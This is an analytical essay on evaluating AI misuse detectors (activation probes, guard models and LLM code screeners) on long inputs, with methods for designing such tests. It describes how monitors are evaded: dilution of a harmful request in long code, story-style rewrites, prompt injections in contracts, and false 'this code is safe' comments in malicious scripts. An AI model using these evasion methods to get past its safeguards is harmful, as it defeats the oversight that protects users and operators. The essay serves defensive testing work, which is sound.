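In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared pooling rules on very long inputs. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With one exception, they trained the probes only on shorter inputs, and they set every threshold without using long inputs.

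The long test prompts consist of requests surrounded by code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, with a maximum of 1,040,000. The long attacks have the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The short attacks are all under 10,000 tokens, and even a 10,000-token request would make up only about 1% of a 900,000-token prompt.

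| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
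| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The averages missed attacks and the maxima flagged harmless inputs, as the worked model would predict when a threshold set for short inputs is reused on long ones. If a tester keeps the one-window threshold of 2.33 for inputs of 100 windows, the payload must fill about 58% of the input for the mean to have a 50% chance of detecting it, while the maximum flags 63% of harmless inputs.

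Two pairs of rows come close to isolating the effect of the pooling rule. The moving-average probe uses weights trained for mean pooling. Switching from the mean to a moving average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, but raised false alarms on long inputs from 0.5% to 13.55%. Replacing attention with a maximum after training also reduced misses and increased false alarms. The probes had evidently learned to recognise the harmful requests, but missed them when the scores were averaged over the surrounding code.

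The false-alarm rate of probes that use maximum pooling varied a lot between designs. These probes have several heads, each of which learns its own way of scoring tokens, and they add up the highest score from each head. The 20-head version missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of long harmless inputs, while the version with the default number of heads flagged 7.76%. Results for some maximum-pooling designs also varied widely with the random starting point of training, so the 82.14% rate may not be typical of maximum pooling.

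Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further work. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. A million-token prompt contains about a million windows, so if their scores were independent, nearly every long harmless prompt would have triggered an alarm. Only 1.23% did, which is further evidence that the scores of windows in the same text are far from independent.

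Attention pooling also worked well after training on long inputs, missing 1.34% of long attacks and flagging 1.17% of long harmless prompts. It can therefore handle a million tokens, but a probe trained on short inputs does not learn to weight the payload heavily enough. Training on the long inputs cost 22 times as much, mainly because their activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

Language models prompted to act as detectors gave mixed results on long inputs, even though they can read a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 11.37% and 55.41%, respectively.

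Better pooling did not help with payloads that look harmless. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them, even though these prompts were short. For long inputs, Kramár and colleagues give one miss rate for all three positions of the harmful request, so the effect of position is unclear. Their long prompts are also all close to the maximum length, so it is unclear where between 10,000 and 900,000 tokens the mean and attention probes began to fail.

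### When the evidence is spread out

An earlier paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), compared six pooling rules for probes trained to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, the mean and a related average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight did best. The maximum and the rolling window came close on only one dataset, which consisted of medical dialogues.

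Their explanation is that judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation. The evidence is also spread out in the worked model with 30 weak windows, where mean pooling caught 75% of inputs and max pooling caught 10%. When a harmful request is buried in unrelated code, the evidence is instead concentrated in one place. Testers should therefore use test data in which the evidence is spread out about as much as in the attacks they expect, or they may select the wrong pooling rule.

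Averaging can also hurt detection in short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Using only the last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, taking the maximum gave 0.885, and averaging over all tokens gave 0.853. Averaging over only the model's response raised the AUROC to 0.932, so most of the loss came from including the prompt, which contained little information about the verdict.

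Some newer probes use a compromise between the mean and the maximum. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, wanted to reduce false alarms on harmless scientific conversations that mention dangerous substances. They average scores over windows of 16 tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues do, and then take the mean of the *K* highest windows:

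score = (1/*K*) × (sum of the *K* highest window averages)

When *K* is 1, this is rolling-window pooling, and when *K* equals the number of windows, it is close to the mean. He and colleagues use 8, aiming to require several windows to support a verdict. But neighbouring windows overlap, so one extreme token raises 16 windows at once, and the rule requires less separate evidence than it seems to. They also add a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations, which should help with such spikes.

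At a false positive rate of 1%, the combination raised the detection rate by 35.55% over strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. The conversations in the chemical and biological tests averaged about 3,000 tokens. On more general data averaging about 300 tokens, the improvement over Cunningham and colleagues' design was small, and on some models another probe did slightly better.

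A recurrent probe is another alternative to a fixed average. It updates a small internal state with every token and can learn what to retain. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared a recurrent probe with an attention probe on long AI agent sessions. They divided the sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled the chunks separately. They measured detection with a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates below 10%, on which chance is 0.5.

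The recurrent probe was much better than the attention probe at locating harmful chunks, scoring 0.884 against 0.786. The gap was only 0.950 against 0.930 for whole sessions, where the score is based on the highest-scoring chunk. This is probably because the attention probe averages over everything since the start of the session, so one harmful request can keep the score high during later harmless replies. That makes harm hard to locate but has little effect on detecting whether a session contains any.

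A detector can also flag a malicious session for the wrong reason. In 279 of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the recurrent probe's first alert came before the first chunk labelled harmful. Some of these alerts may reflect labelling errors, since Alfano and colleagues found that many of the chunks it flagged in harmful sessions looked harmful despite being labelled harmless. Still, a tester who records only whether the input was flagged would count all 279 as successes.

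The recurrent probe raised few false alarms on long inputs, even though Alfano and colleagues had cut their training sessions to about 221,000 tokens. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, while the attention probe flagged 1.62%. There is less evidence on detection at such lengths. All the detectors did worse on chunks that came later in a session, but only 29 sessions in that analysis had at least 128,000 tokens before the chunk. The later chunks also differed in content, so Alfano and colleagues do not attribute the decline to length alone.

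## Designing a test that separates amount, share and length

The test on Gemini prompts did not show at what length the averaging probes began to fail. A tester can find out by running the same payload at a series of lengths. But adding text around a payload also lowers its share of the text, so a drop in detection could be due to the greater length, the smaller share, or both.

Since amount, share and length never change one at a time, a tester has to hold one fixed while the other two change. With a payload of 200 words, the comparisons might be:

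- Fixed amount: 200 words of payload in an input of 2,000, then in one of 20,000. The share falls from 10% to 1%.
- Fixed share: 200 words in 2,000, then 2,000 words in 20,000.
- Fixed length: 200 words in 20,000, then 2,000 words in 20,000.

Any two of these comparisons determine the third. If detection falls by 40 points with the amount fixed and then rises by 25 with the length fixed, it must have fallen by 15 with the share fixed.

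### LongGuard's two sets

LongGuard is a good template for such a test. Chen and colleagues took about 15,200 short passages from 17 existing safety benchmarks. The passages were user prompts and model responses already labelled safe or unsafe. They built inputs at eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words.

One set of inputs pads each unsafe passage with Wikipedia text, so as the input gets longer, the amount of unsafe text stays fixed and its share falls. The other set pads the passage with copies of itself, so the amount grows with length while the share stays at 100%. Both sets use the same passages, so two inputs of equal length made from the same passage differ only in whether the padding is Wikipedia text or copies.

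| Average detection rate | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 points |
| Repetition | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 points |

The sets differ by 9 points at 256 words because most of the passages are much shorter than that, so the filler already dilutes them. At 32,768 words the gap is 42 points.

Subtracting one change from the other gives a loss of 33 points from dilution and 18 from length only if length does the same harm in both sets, which may not be true. The repetition set gains payload as it gets longer, and the extra payload may offset some of the harm, in which case length alone accounts for a loss of more than 18 points. Heavy repetition may also prompt a guard to flag an input, regardless of its content. Chen and colleagues did not repeat any safe passages, so their results do not show whether guards could still tell harmful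 from harmless text in these inputs or were flagging anything long and repetitive. A tester who copies the design should add repeated harmless passages.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the neutral-text results by share. Detection in responses fell from 83.5% where the payload was at least half the input to 33.6% where it was under 0.5%, much like the fall in prompts. This mostly repeats the length result, because a 100-word payload makes up less than 0.5% of an input only when the input is longer than 20,000 words. Ghorbanpour and Fraser provide cleaner evidence on share because they varied it while keeping prompt length fixed.

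Their results also show why a tester should plot detection and false positives separately. A combined measure of accuracy on harmful and harmless sentences often stopped improving, or got worse, when the harmful share rose from 25% to 50%. The models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences, but they also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones.

### Differences between guards

The 15 guards in LongGuard are 13 models, two of which ran in both a strict and a loose mode. The averages above leave out the loose modes. Individual guards varied enormously:

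| Guard | Detection, 256 words | Detection, 4,096 words | Detection, 32,768 words | Harmless flagged, 256 words | Harmless flagged, 32,768 words | Unparseable, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
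| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 84.6% | 68.7% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% | 39.7% |

Performance on short inputs was a poor predictor of performance on long ones. WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words, but at 32,768 words it caught only 2 of 2,200 unsafe inputs, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had lost only 15 points. The curves also differed in shape. PolyGuard held up well to 4,096 words and then dropped, whereas NemotronGuard V2 reached its low point at a shorter length and then partly recovered. A test at only two lengths would miss both patterns.

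Part of WildGuard's drop may be due to a hard limit on input size. WildGuard is built on Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose chat version accepts at most about 32,000 tokens, according to Ghorbanpour and Fraser. English text usually takes more than one token per word, so inputs of 32,768 words would not fit. But WildGuard had already fallen to 13.7% at 4,096 words, far below the limit.

### Harmless inputs and unparseable answers

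A tester also needs the false positive rate at every length. In LongGuard, the share of harmless inputs that guards correctly passed rose by an average of only 1.3 points between the shortest and longest inputs across the 15 rows of results. Chen and colleagues conclude that long context mainly weakens the detection of unsafe text.

However, the flat average combines two opposite trends. In 11 of the 15 rows, guards flagged fewer harmless inputs at 32,768 words than at 256. In the other four, they flagged more, and those four guards also gave the most unparseable answers, meaning answers that did not follow the required format. Chen and colleagues counted every unparseable answer as wrong, so it was a miss on an unsafe input and a false alarm on a harmless one.

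This convention matters a great deal for WildGuard, which failed to give a valid answer on about 1,509 of the 3,800 inputs at 32,768 words. At most 689 of these were harmless, because that is the total number of harmless inputs counted as flagged. So at least 820 of the 2,200 unsafe inputs, or 37%, got no valid answer. WildGuard therefore stops at least 37% of attacks if the operator blocks every input that gets no valid answer, but 0.1% if the operator lets those inputs through. For GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, invalid answers could account for up to 11 percentage points of the misses at 32,768 words, which is most of its loss. A tester should therefore record three outcomes (flagged, passed and no valid answer), then apply the deployed system's rule.

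Harmless inputs also help to show whether a guard has become worse at recognising attacks or merely flags fewer inputs of every kind. Qwen3Guard-Stream's detection fell by 66 points, but its false positive rate also fell, from 21.5% to 4.8%. If its scores were normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless inputs, resetting the threshold at 32,768 words to flag 21.5% of harmless inputs again would bring detection back to about 49%. Roughly 30 of the 66 points would then come from the shift in scores, and the other 36 from a reduced ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

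Chen and colleagues' harmless inputs were probably easier to classify than live traffic. To keep harmful content out of the filler, they ran every chunk of Wikipedia text through a group of guards from the same list and dropped any chunk that at least one guard flagged. This filtering helps keep the labels correct, but the remaining text is unusually bland and should raise few false alarms.

The harmless version of an input should differ from the malicious one as little as possible. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven prompt-injection guards on legal contracts. A contract's original score strongly predicted its score after alteration, so they compared each altered contract with its own original. They also inserted harmless sentences as controls. On their own collection of contracts, the guard with the best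 overall separation ranked contracts with an injection above their originals with an AUROC of 0.898. The same guard ranked contracts with a harmless insertion above their originals with an AUROC of 0.833, so it was largely detecting the edit itself, which comparing attacks only with clean originals would not have shown.

### The payload alone

Before testing dilution, a tester should check that the detector flags the payload by itself. Heimann and colleagues tested detectors on each payload alone and then inside 60 contracts. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four payloads worded like typical prompt injections. When the same three were inside contracts, dilution reduced detection to only 2% of the documents, even though the detector read them in chunks of about 512 tokens. It flagged none of five other payloads written in contract language even when they stood alone, so those payloads can't show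 whether surrounding text reduces detection.

The test also needs harmless text of the same length as the payload alone, because some guards flag text just for being short. Heimann and colleagues scored 300 harmless contract excerpts at 24 lengths, starting from two tokens. Prompt Guard 1's false-positive rate fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. If such a guard flags a 60-token payload alone but not inside a document, the reason may simply be that the input is no longer short.

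### Position, filler and truncation

Position can change detection as much as length does. Chen and colleagues placed payloads at the start, at the end and at three points between. In prompts of 256 words, detection was 7 points higher at the two ends than in the middle, and at 16,384 words the difference was 31 points. At 32,768 words, detection of payloads at the end of prompts dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%. In responses, detection was best at the start at every length. In prompts of 1,500 tokens, Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that detection was best at the start and worst at the end. A test that always puts the payload at the end could therefore overstate one detector's performance and understate another's.

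The type of filler mattered less in LongGuard than in Biswas's comparison of coherent and meaningless text. Guards caught 2 to 4 points more when the Wikipedia text was on a topic related to the payload than when it was random. Chen and colleagues then tested six guards with chat conversations, code or Chinese text instead. Detection fell by 41, 35 and 33 points, respectively, between the shortest and longest inputs. With only 50 unsafe passages at each length, the differences between these three figures may be due to chance, but detection clearly fell with all three fillers.

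Testers also need to log how much of each input the detector processed. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a guard with a limit of 256 tokens. In one task, it had to check an answer that came after a long passage. The limit cut off both the question and the answer in over 60% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens and in all longer ones, so a detection curve from such a test would mostly show the effect of truncation.

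Software settings can change along with length too. When a system processes several texts together, it often adds blank tokens to the shorter ones so that all are the same length. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small classifiers and found that changing only this padding altered about 10% of verdicts. All of these changes were in classifiers built on GPT-2, where padding shifted the position numbers of the real words. Two newer pretrained models changed no verdicts, so many guards are probably immune. Still, keeping the padding, batch size and numerical precision constant takes little effort, and recording scores as well as verdicts will reveal changes too small to flip a verdict.

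### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues also looked inside six of the guards to see why neutral text causes misses. They measured three quantities in turn:

1. Attention: how much of the model's attention at the last token of the input, where it produces its verdict, goes to the payload.
2. Margin: the model's score for the answer "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The guard flags the input if this is positive.
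3. Verdict: the fraction of unsafe inputs that the guard flags.

As neutral text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the payload's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. This drop was far smaller than evenly spread attention would have produced, since the inputs had become 128 times as long. Margins fell in all six guards, and in several of them the margins for many unsafe inputs dropped below zero. With repetition, attention to the payload rose and margins mostly held steady or increased slightly. The 18-point loss in the repetition set therefore probably came mainly from the other guards or from unparseable answers.

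Chen and colleagues then compared attention, margin and detection across 48 combinations of guard and length. After they removed the trend with length, attention correlated with margin at 0.65, margin with detection at 0.83, and attention with detection at 0.56. Guards that kept more attention on the payload than expected for a given length also tended to detect more.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sign of the margin determines the verdict, so a high correlation between the two is almost guaranteed. The 48 combinations come from only six guards, so they are far from independent. Another difference between the guards, such as their training data, could also affect both attention and detection.

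Interventions provide better evidence of cause. When Chen and colleagues hid everything except the payload and the guard's own instructions in inputs of 8,192 words or more, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left the same number of filler tokens visible in place of the payload, detection fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input did not by itself restore detection. Since hiding the surrounding text changed neither the payload nor the guard, that text must have caused many of the misses. Chunked detection, which splits a long input and checks each part, relies on the same effect.

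The guards flagged 24.0% of inputs that contained only filler and no payload. Measured against that rate, the payload raised detection by only about 24 percentage points in the full input and about 46 points when it was alone.

Hiding the filler also changes everything else the model computes from that text, so it doesn't show that the filler does harm through attention. Chen and colleagues tested attention directly. They took the 5% of attention heads (the parallel units that read from other tokens) that most reliably picked out the payload, and increased those heads' attention to it. Multiplying that attention by 2, 4 and 8 raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while doing the same in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in those heads therefore influences the verdict, but the gains are small compared with the loss from dilution, so the experiment does not establish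 that lost attention explains most of that loss.

### How many payloads a test needs

Suppose a detector catches 80% of payloads at 2,000 words, and a tester wants to detect a fall to 70% at 20,000 words. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the level often treated as the minimum.

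If the tester uses different payloads at the two lengths, the number needed at each is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which encodes the 5% and the 80%. Here *n* is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or 291 payloads at each length and 582 in all.

Running the same payloads at both lengths usually takes fewer. Some payloads are blatant and others subtle, and with different payloads at each length, a few more subtle ones in one group can look like an effect of length. In a paired design, each payload is compared with itself. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, the variance of the difference is then

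Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are a payload's results in the two conditions. The more the two conditions agree about which payloads are easy, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the matching formula for yes-or-no verdicts. It is easier to use when written in terms of *d*, the fraction of payloads whose verdict changes between the two lengths:

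*N* = 7.85 × [*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If detection falls from 80% to 70%, *d* must be at least 10%, because at least that share of payloads must change from caught to missed. If a payload's verdict at one length were independent of its verdict at the other, *d* would be 38%. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses these two bounds to calculate best and worst cases for medical tests.

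| Design | Verdicts that change | Payloads needed | Inputs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, all changes are losses | 10% | 71 | 142 |
| Paired, 15% lost and 5% gained | 20% | 150 | 300 |
| Paired, verdicts unrelated | 38% | 291 | 582 |
| Different payloads at each length | – | 582 | 582 |

A small pilot can estimate *d*. Without one, 291 is the safe choice. Kotawala applied the paired formula to 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions, and it reduced the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15 compared with an unpaired formula. Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that uses the variance of one condition instead of the variance of the difference, and so gives only half the necessary sample size.

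McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse paired verdicts. It counts only the payloads whose verdict changes. If 23 of 150 payloads go from caught to missed and 8 go the other way, the test statistic is (23 − 8)² / (23 + 8), or 7.3, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the ordinary and mid-*p* versions of the test need fewer pairs than the exact conditional version, which is more conservative.

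Small tests can detect only large changes, even when they are paired. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within what they are authorised to do, runs 45 scenarios under each condition. If a fifth of the verdicts change, then by the formula above, 45 pairs can reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more.

LongGuard is paired between its two sets but not across lengths, because each payload appears at only one length. It compensates by using 1,100 different unsafe passages per length, enough to detect differences of about 6 points between two lengths for one guard. Every passage appears twice in the neutral-text inputs, once with related filler and once with random filler, so the 2,200 unsafe inputs at each length are not all independent observations.

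Results for the same payload at different positions may also be correlated, which reduces the effective sample size. Testing 150 payloads at five positions gives 750 inputs, but if results for the same payload have a correlation of 0.6, these are equivalent to only about 750 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or 221, independent inputs. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

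Making several comparisons also raises the number of payloads needed, because each comparison adds another chance of a false finding. With six planned comparisons, a simple correction divides the 5% risk by six, which raises the 150 payloads in the table to 231. An alternative for a large grid is a mixed model, which estimates the effects of length, share and position together while allowing for some payloads being easier than others. NIST's report AI 800-3 illustrates this approach with data from 22 language models.

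### A minimal grid

The following six conditions separate the main effects. Each 200-word payload appears in every condition, and neutral filler makes up the rest of the input.

| Condition | Payload words | Lure words | Total length | Payload share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Payload alone | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100% |
| B. Short input | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 10% |
| C. Long input | 200 | 0 | 20,000 | 1% |
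| D. Long input, ten different payloads | 2,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 10% |
| E. Long input, ten copies | 2,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 10% |
| F. Short input with lures | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

Conditions A, B and C contain the same amount of payload, so together they show how detection changes as length increases and the payload's share falls. Comparing B with D shows the effect of greater length at a fixed share, and comparing C with D shows the effect of more payload at a fixed length. D and E differ only in whether the added payload is new text or copies. In F, lures replace filler, so any difference from B comes from the lures and not from dilution.

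The payload, or the block of payloads in D and E, should sit in the middle of the input. Running C again with the payload at the start and at the end tests the effect of position in the condition where it is likely to matter most. With 231 payloads, the full test has 1,848 malicious inputs.

Each adversarial input needs a harmless version that keeps the same filler and lures but replaces the payload with an ordinary passage of the same length and style. Comparing the two shows whether the detector is reacting to the payload or to the way the tester built the input. However, 231 harmless versions are too few to measure a low false positive rate. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless inputs at each length, which can be ordinary documents from the traffic that the detector will screen.

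For each input, the tester should record the score, the verdict or the lack of a valid one, and the number of tokens the detector actually read. If detection drops from B to C, testing two or three lengths in between will show whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

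## Reading a detection curve: false safety claims in malicious code

Most published tests give summary tables instead of a full grid, so readers have to work out the effects of amount, share and length. The study in Cloudflare's *Threat report*, for example, varied the number of lures in malicious scripts from 0 to 1,000. Cloudflare concluded that a few lures help the attacker, while very many expose the attack. The study's tables contain good evidence that very many lures raise suspicion, but much weaker evidence that a few help.

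### The experiment

Cloudflare runs customers' code on its network through a service called Workers, and uses LLMs to help screen that code for abuse. After finding a script padded with false safety notices, its researchers tested similar notices in snippets of about 1,500 words, placing them as comments in one block at the top. The notices made most of the cheaper models more likely to flag the code as malicious.

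The larger experiment used 100 whole scripts that Cloudflare had already blocked as malicious or abusive: 52 for phishing, 35 for proxies or tunnels, and the rest for file hosting or streaming abuse. The researchers made 23 variants of each, with up to 1,000 comments scattered at random between statements. The comments claimed, in English or one of four other languages, that the code was safe. The researchers then asked seven LLMs whether each script was malicious, making 18,400 calls in all. Cloudflare does not name the models, but labels three "frontier" and the four faster, cheaper ones "non-frontier".

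The table gives the percentage of scripts that each model flagged, with comments in English.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
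| Average | 68.0% | 67.4% | 74.6% |

Cloudflare describes a U-shaped curve in which up to 20 comments lower detection and 1,000 trigger a "repetition alarm" that raises it again.

### One model out of seven

That description is based mainly on non-frontier model 1, which fell from 90% to 67% and then rose to 72%. Four of the other six models rose at both steps. Without non-frontier model 1, the average rises from 64.3% to 67.5% and then to 75.0%.

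Three points are also very few for judging a curve's shape. If each model's three rates came in random order, the middle point would be the lowest a third of the time, so we would expect two or three of the seven models to show a dip by chance. Two models showed one, non-frontier models 1 and 3.

In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) counts a curve as U-shaped only if it has a falling stretch and a rising stretch that are each statistically significant. The usual method, fitting a quadratic curve, is less strict and can produce a U where the data only level off.

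Non-frontier model 1's drop from 90 flagged scripts to 67 meets this standard if the model gave a verdict on all 100 scripts both times. In that case, at most 10 scripts could have gone from missed to caught, so the net loss of 23 means at most 33 went from caught to missed. McNemar's test statistic is therefore at least 23² / 43, or 12.3, far above the 3.84 needed.

The rise from 67% to 72%, by contrast, is not significant on the exact version of the test, which gives a *p*-value of 0.0625 even if five scripts went from missed to caught and none went the other way. The ordinary version would count that one case as significant, but not if a single script had gone the other way. The same is true of non-frontier model 3's five-point fall, and its later rise amounts to one script. None of the seven models therefore shows a convincing U-shaped curve.

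### Files too large to read whole

Non-frontier model 1 also had the smallest context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once), at 376 KB. The largest, frontier model 3's, was 2.8 MB. Cloudflare cut 47 scripts down to fit the models' limits. A third of the scripts were over 3 MB, too large for any of the models to read in full.

Cloudflare's results by file size combine all the models:

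| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

These combined figures seem to include an eighth run that the per-model table leaves out. The total of 18,400 calls equals 8 × 100 × 23. Eight runs on three scripts would also give 24 verdicts, and 17 of 24 is the reported 70.8%. Seven runs would give 21 verdicts, and no whole number out of 21 matches that rate.

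The two tables together show that at least 20 of the 23 detections non-frontier model 1 lost with 20 comments were in files that did not fit in its window. With 20 comments, all the runs combined missed only about three times on the 54 files under 500 KB, so this model must have caught at least 51 of them. That leaves at most 16 of its 67 detections for the 46 larger files. With no comments, it had flagged 90 scripts, including at least 36 of the larger ones, a difference of at least 20.

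Non-frontier model 1's high starting point is odd for the same reason. To reach 90%, it had to flag at least 23 of the 33 files over 3 MB, though it received at most an eighth of each. The other runs together flagged no more than about a tenth of those files. Perhaps the piece it received often contained the malicious code. But it may also have tended to flag huge, cut-off scripts regardless of their contents, which would account for part of the 90%.

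A false positive rate would help to settle this, but Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs to look for vulnerabilities in both vulnerable and safe code, varying only the context, such as the author's reputation or the verdict of an earlier scan. Reassuring or alarming context mostly changed how likely models were to flag any code, so detection and false positive rates rose or fell together by nearly equal amounts. Models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. If Cloudflare's lures worked the same way, non-frontier model 1 may have become less likely to flag large files without becoming worse at telling malicious ones from harmless ones.

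Cloudflare does not say whether the researchers inserted the 20 lure comments before or after cutting the files, so it is also unclear how many the model received. If they inserted them before, an eighth of a file would contain only two or three.

In the size table, detection without lures falls from 70.0% for files of 1–3 MB to 17.6% for files over 3 MB. Cloudflare attributes the poor results on large files partly to code that fell outside the window and partly to dilution by harmless library code within it. The drop occurs where files outgrow even the largest window, which suggests that truncation explains much of it, but the table doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Removing comments before analysis, one of Cloudflare's recommendations, would not solve this problem, because the models missed over 80% of the largest files even without lures.

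### Share or file size?

Cloudflare's other main claim is that the share of the file taken up by lures matters more than their number. It calls shares under 1% the "bypass zone" and shares over 25% the "fingerprint zone", where the lures themselves give the attack away. The evidence is this table of English variants, which has no row for shares between 10% and 25%:

| Comments as a share of the file | Valid verdicts | Flagged |
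|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

The rows contain different mixes of file sizes. Cloudflare does not publish the length of the comments, but if each is 500 bytes long, 20 of them make up 17% of a file with 50 KB of code, while 1,000 make up only 11% of a file with 4 MB. The lowest row therefore contains mostly large files, and the highest rows contain mostly small ones. Models rarely flagged the largest files even without lures.

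File size is thus a confounder, a third factor linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome, and its effect is large enough to produce the whole pattern. Without lures, the models flagged 96.1% of the files under 500 KB and 32.5% of the larger ones. Files over 500 KB made up 46% of the files in the experiment. If they accounted for about two thirds of the verdicts in the lowest row, detection in that row would be 53.3% even if the lures had no effect. The 98.5% average for shares over 25% is only 2.4 points above the rate for small files without lures.

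Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, had the same problem and measured its effect. Thornton tried some elaborate false comments on only 30 of 100 code samples, and they seemed to raise detection by 2 to 11 points over the baseline for all 100. But the 30 samples were easier to begin with, with a baseline of 98.0% against 90.5% for the other 70. The increase almost disappeared when Thornton compared each sample with its own baseline.

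Cloudflare has not published verdicts for individual scripts, but its size table allows a similar correction. Public health statisticians face the same problem when they compare death rates in places with older and younger populations. As the Washington State Department of Health (2012) explains, they take the death rate in each age group and average these rates using one fixed set of weights. Here the groups are file sizes, and the weights are the numbers of scripts:

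No comments: 0.36 × 94.1 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.03 × 70.8 + 0.10 × 70.0 + 0.33 × 17.6 = 66.8%

One comment: 0.36 × 93.7 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.03 × 65.2 + 0.10 × 69.6 + 0.33 × 13.6 = 65.1%

20 comments: 0.36 × 99.0 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.03 × 63.6 + 0.10 × 72.5 + 0.33 × 12.3 = 66.9%

Cloudflare does not report these averages, which are recalculated from the published tables. With the mix of file sizes held constant, adding one comment lowers detection by 1.7 percentage points, while adding 20 leaves it at its original rate. Combining the rows of the share table gives a similar result, with the models flagging 66.1% of all variants with lures and 67.3% of the originals.

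The average may hide opposite effects. Twenty comments raised detection by 4.9 points in the smallest files, where they take up the largest share, and lowered it by 5.3 points in the largest, which is the direction Cloudflare's theory predicts. In the smallest files, misses fell from 5.9% to 1.0%, so lures probably arouse suspicion there. The evidence from the largest files is weaker, because the drop in detection from 17.6% to 12.3% is only about 14 verdicts. Non-frontier model 1 lost at least 20 in files over 500 KB, so it could account for the whole decline.

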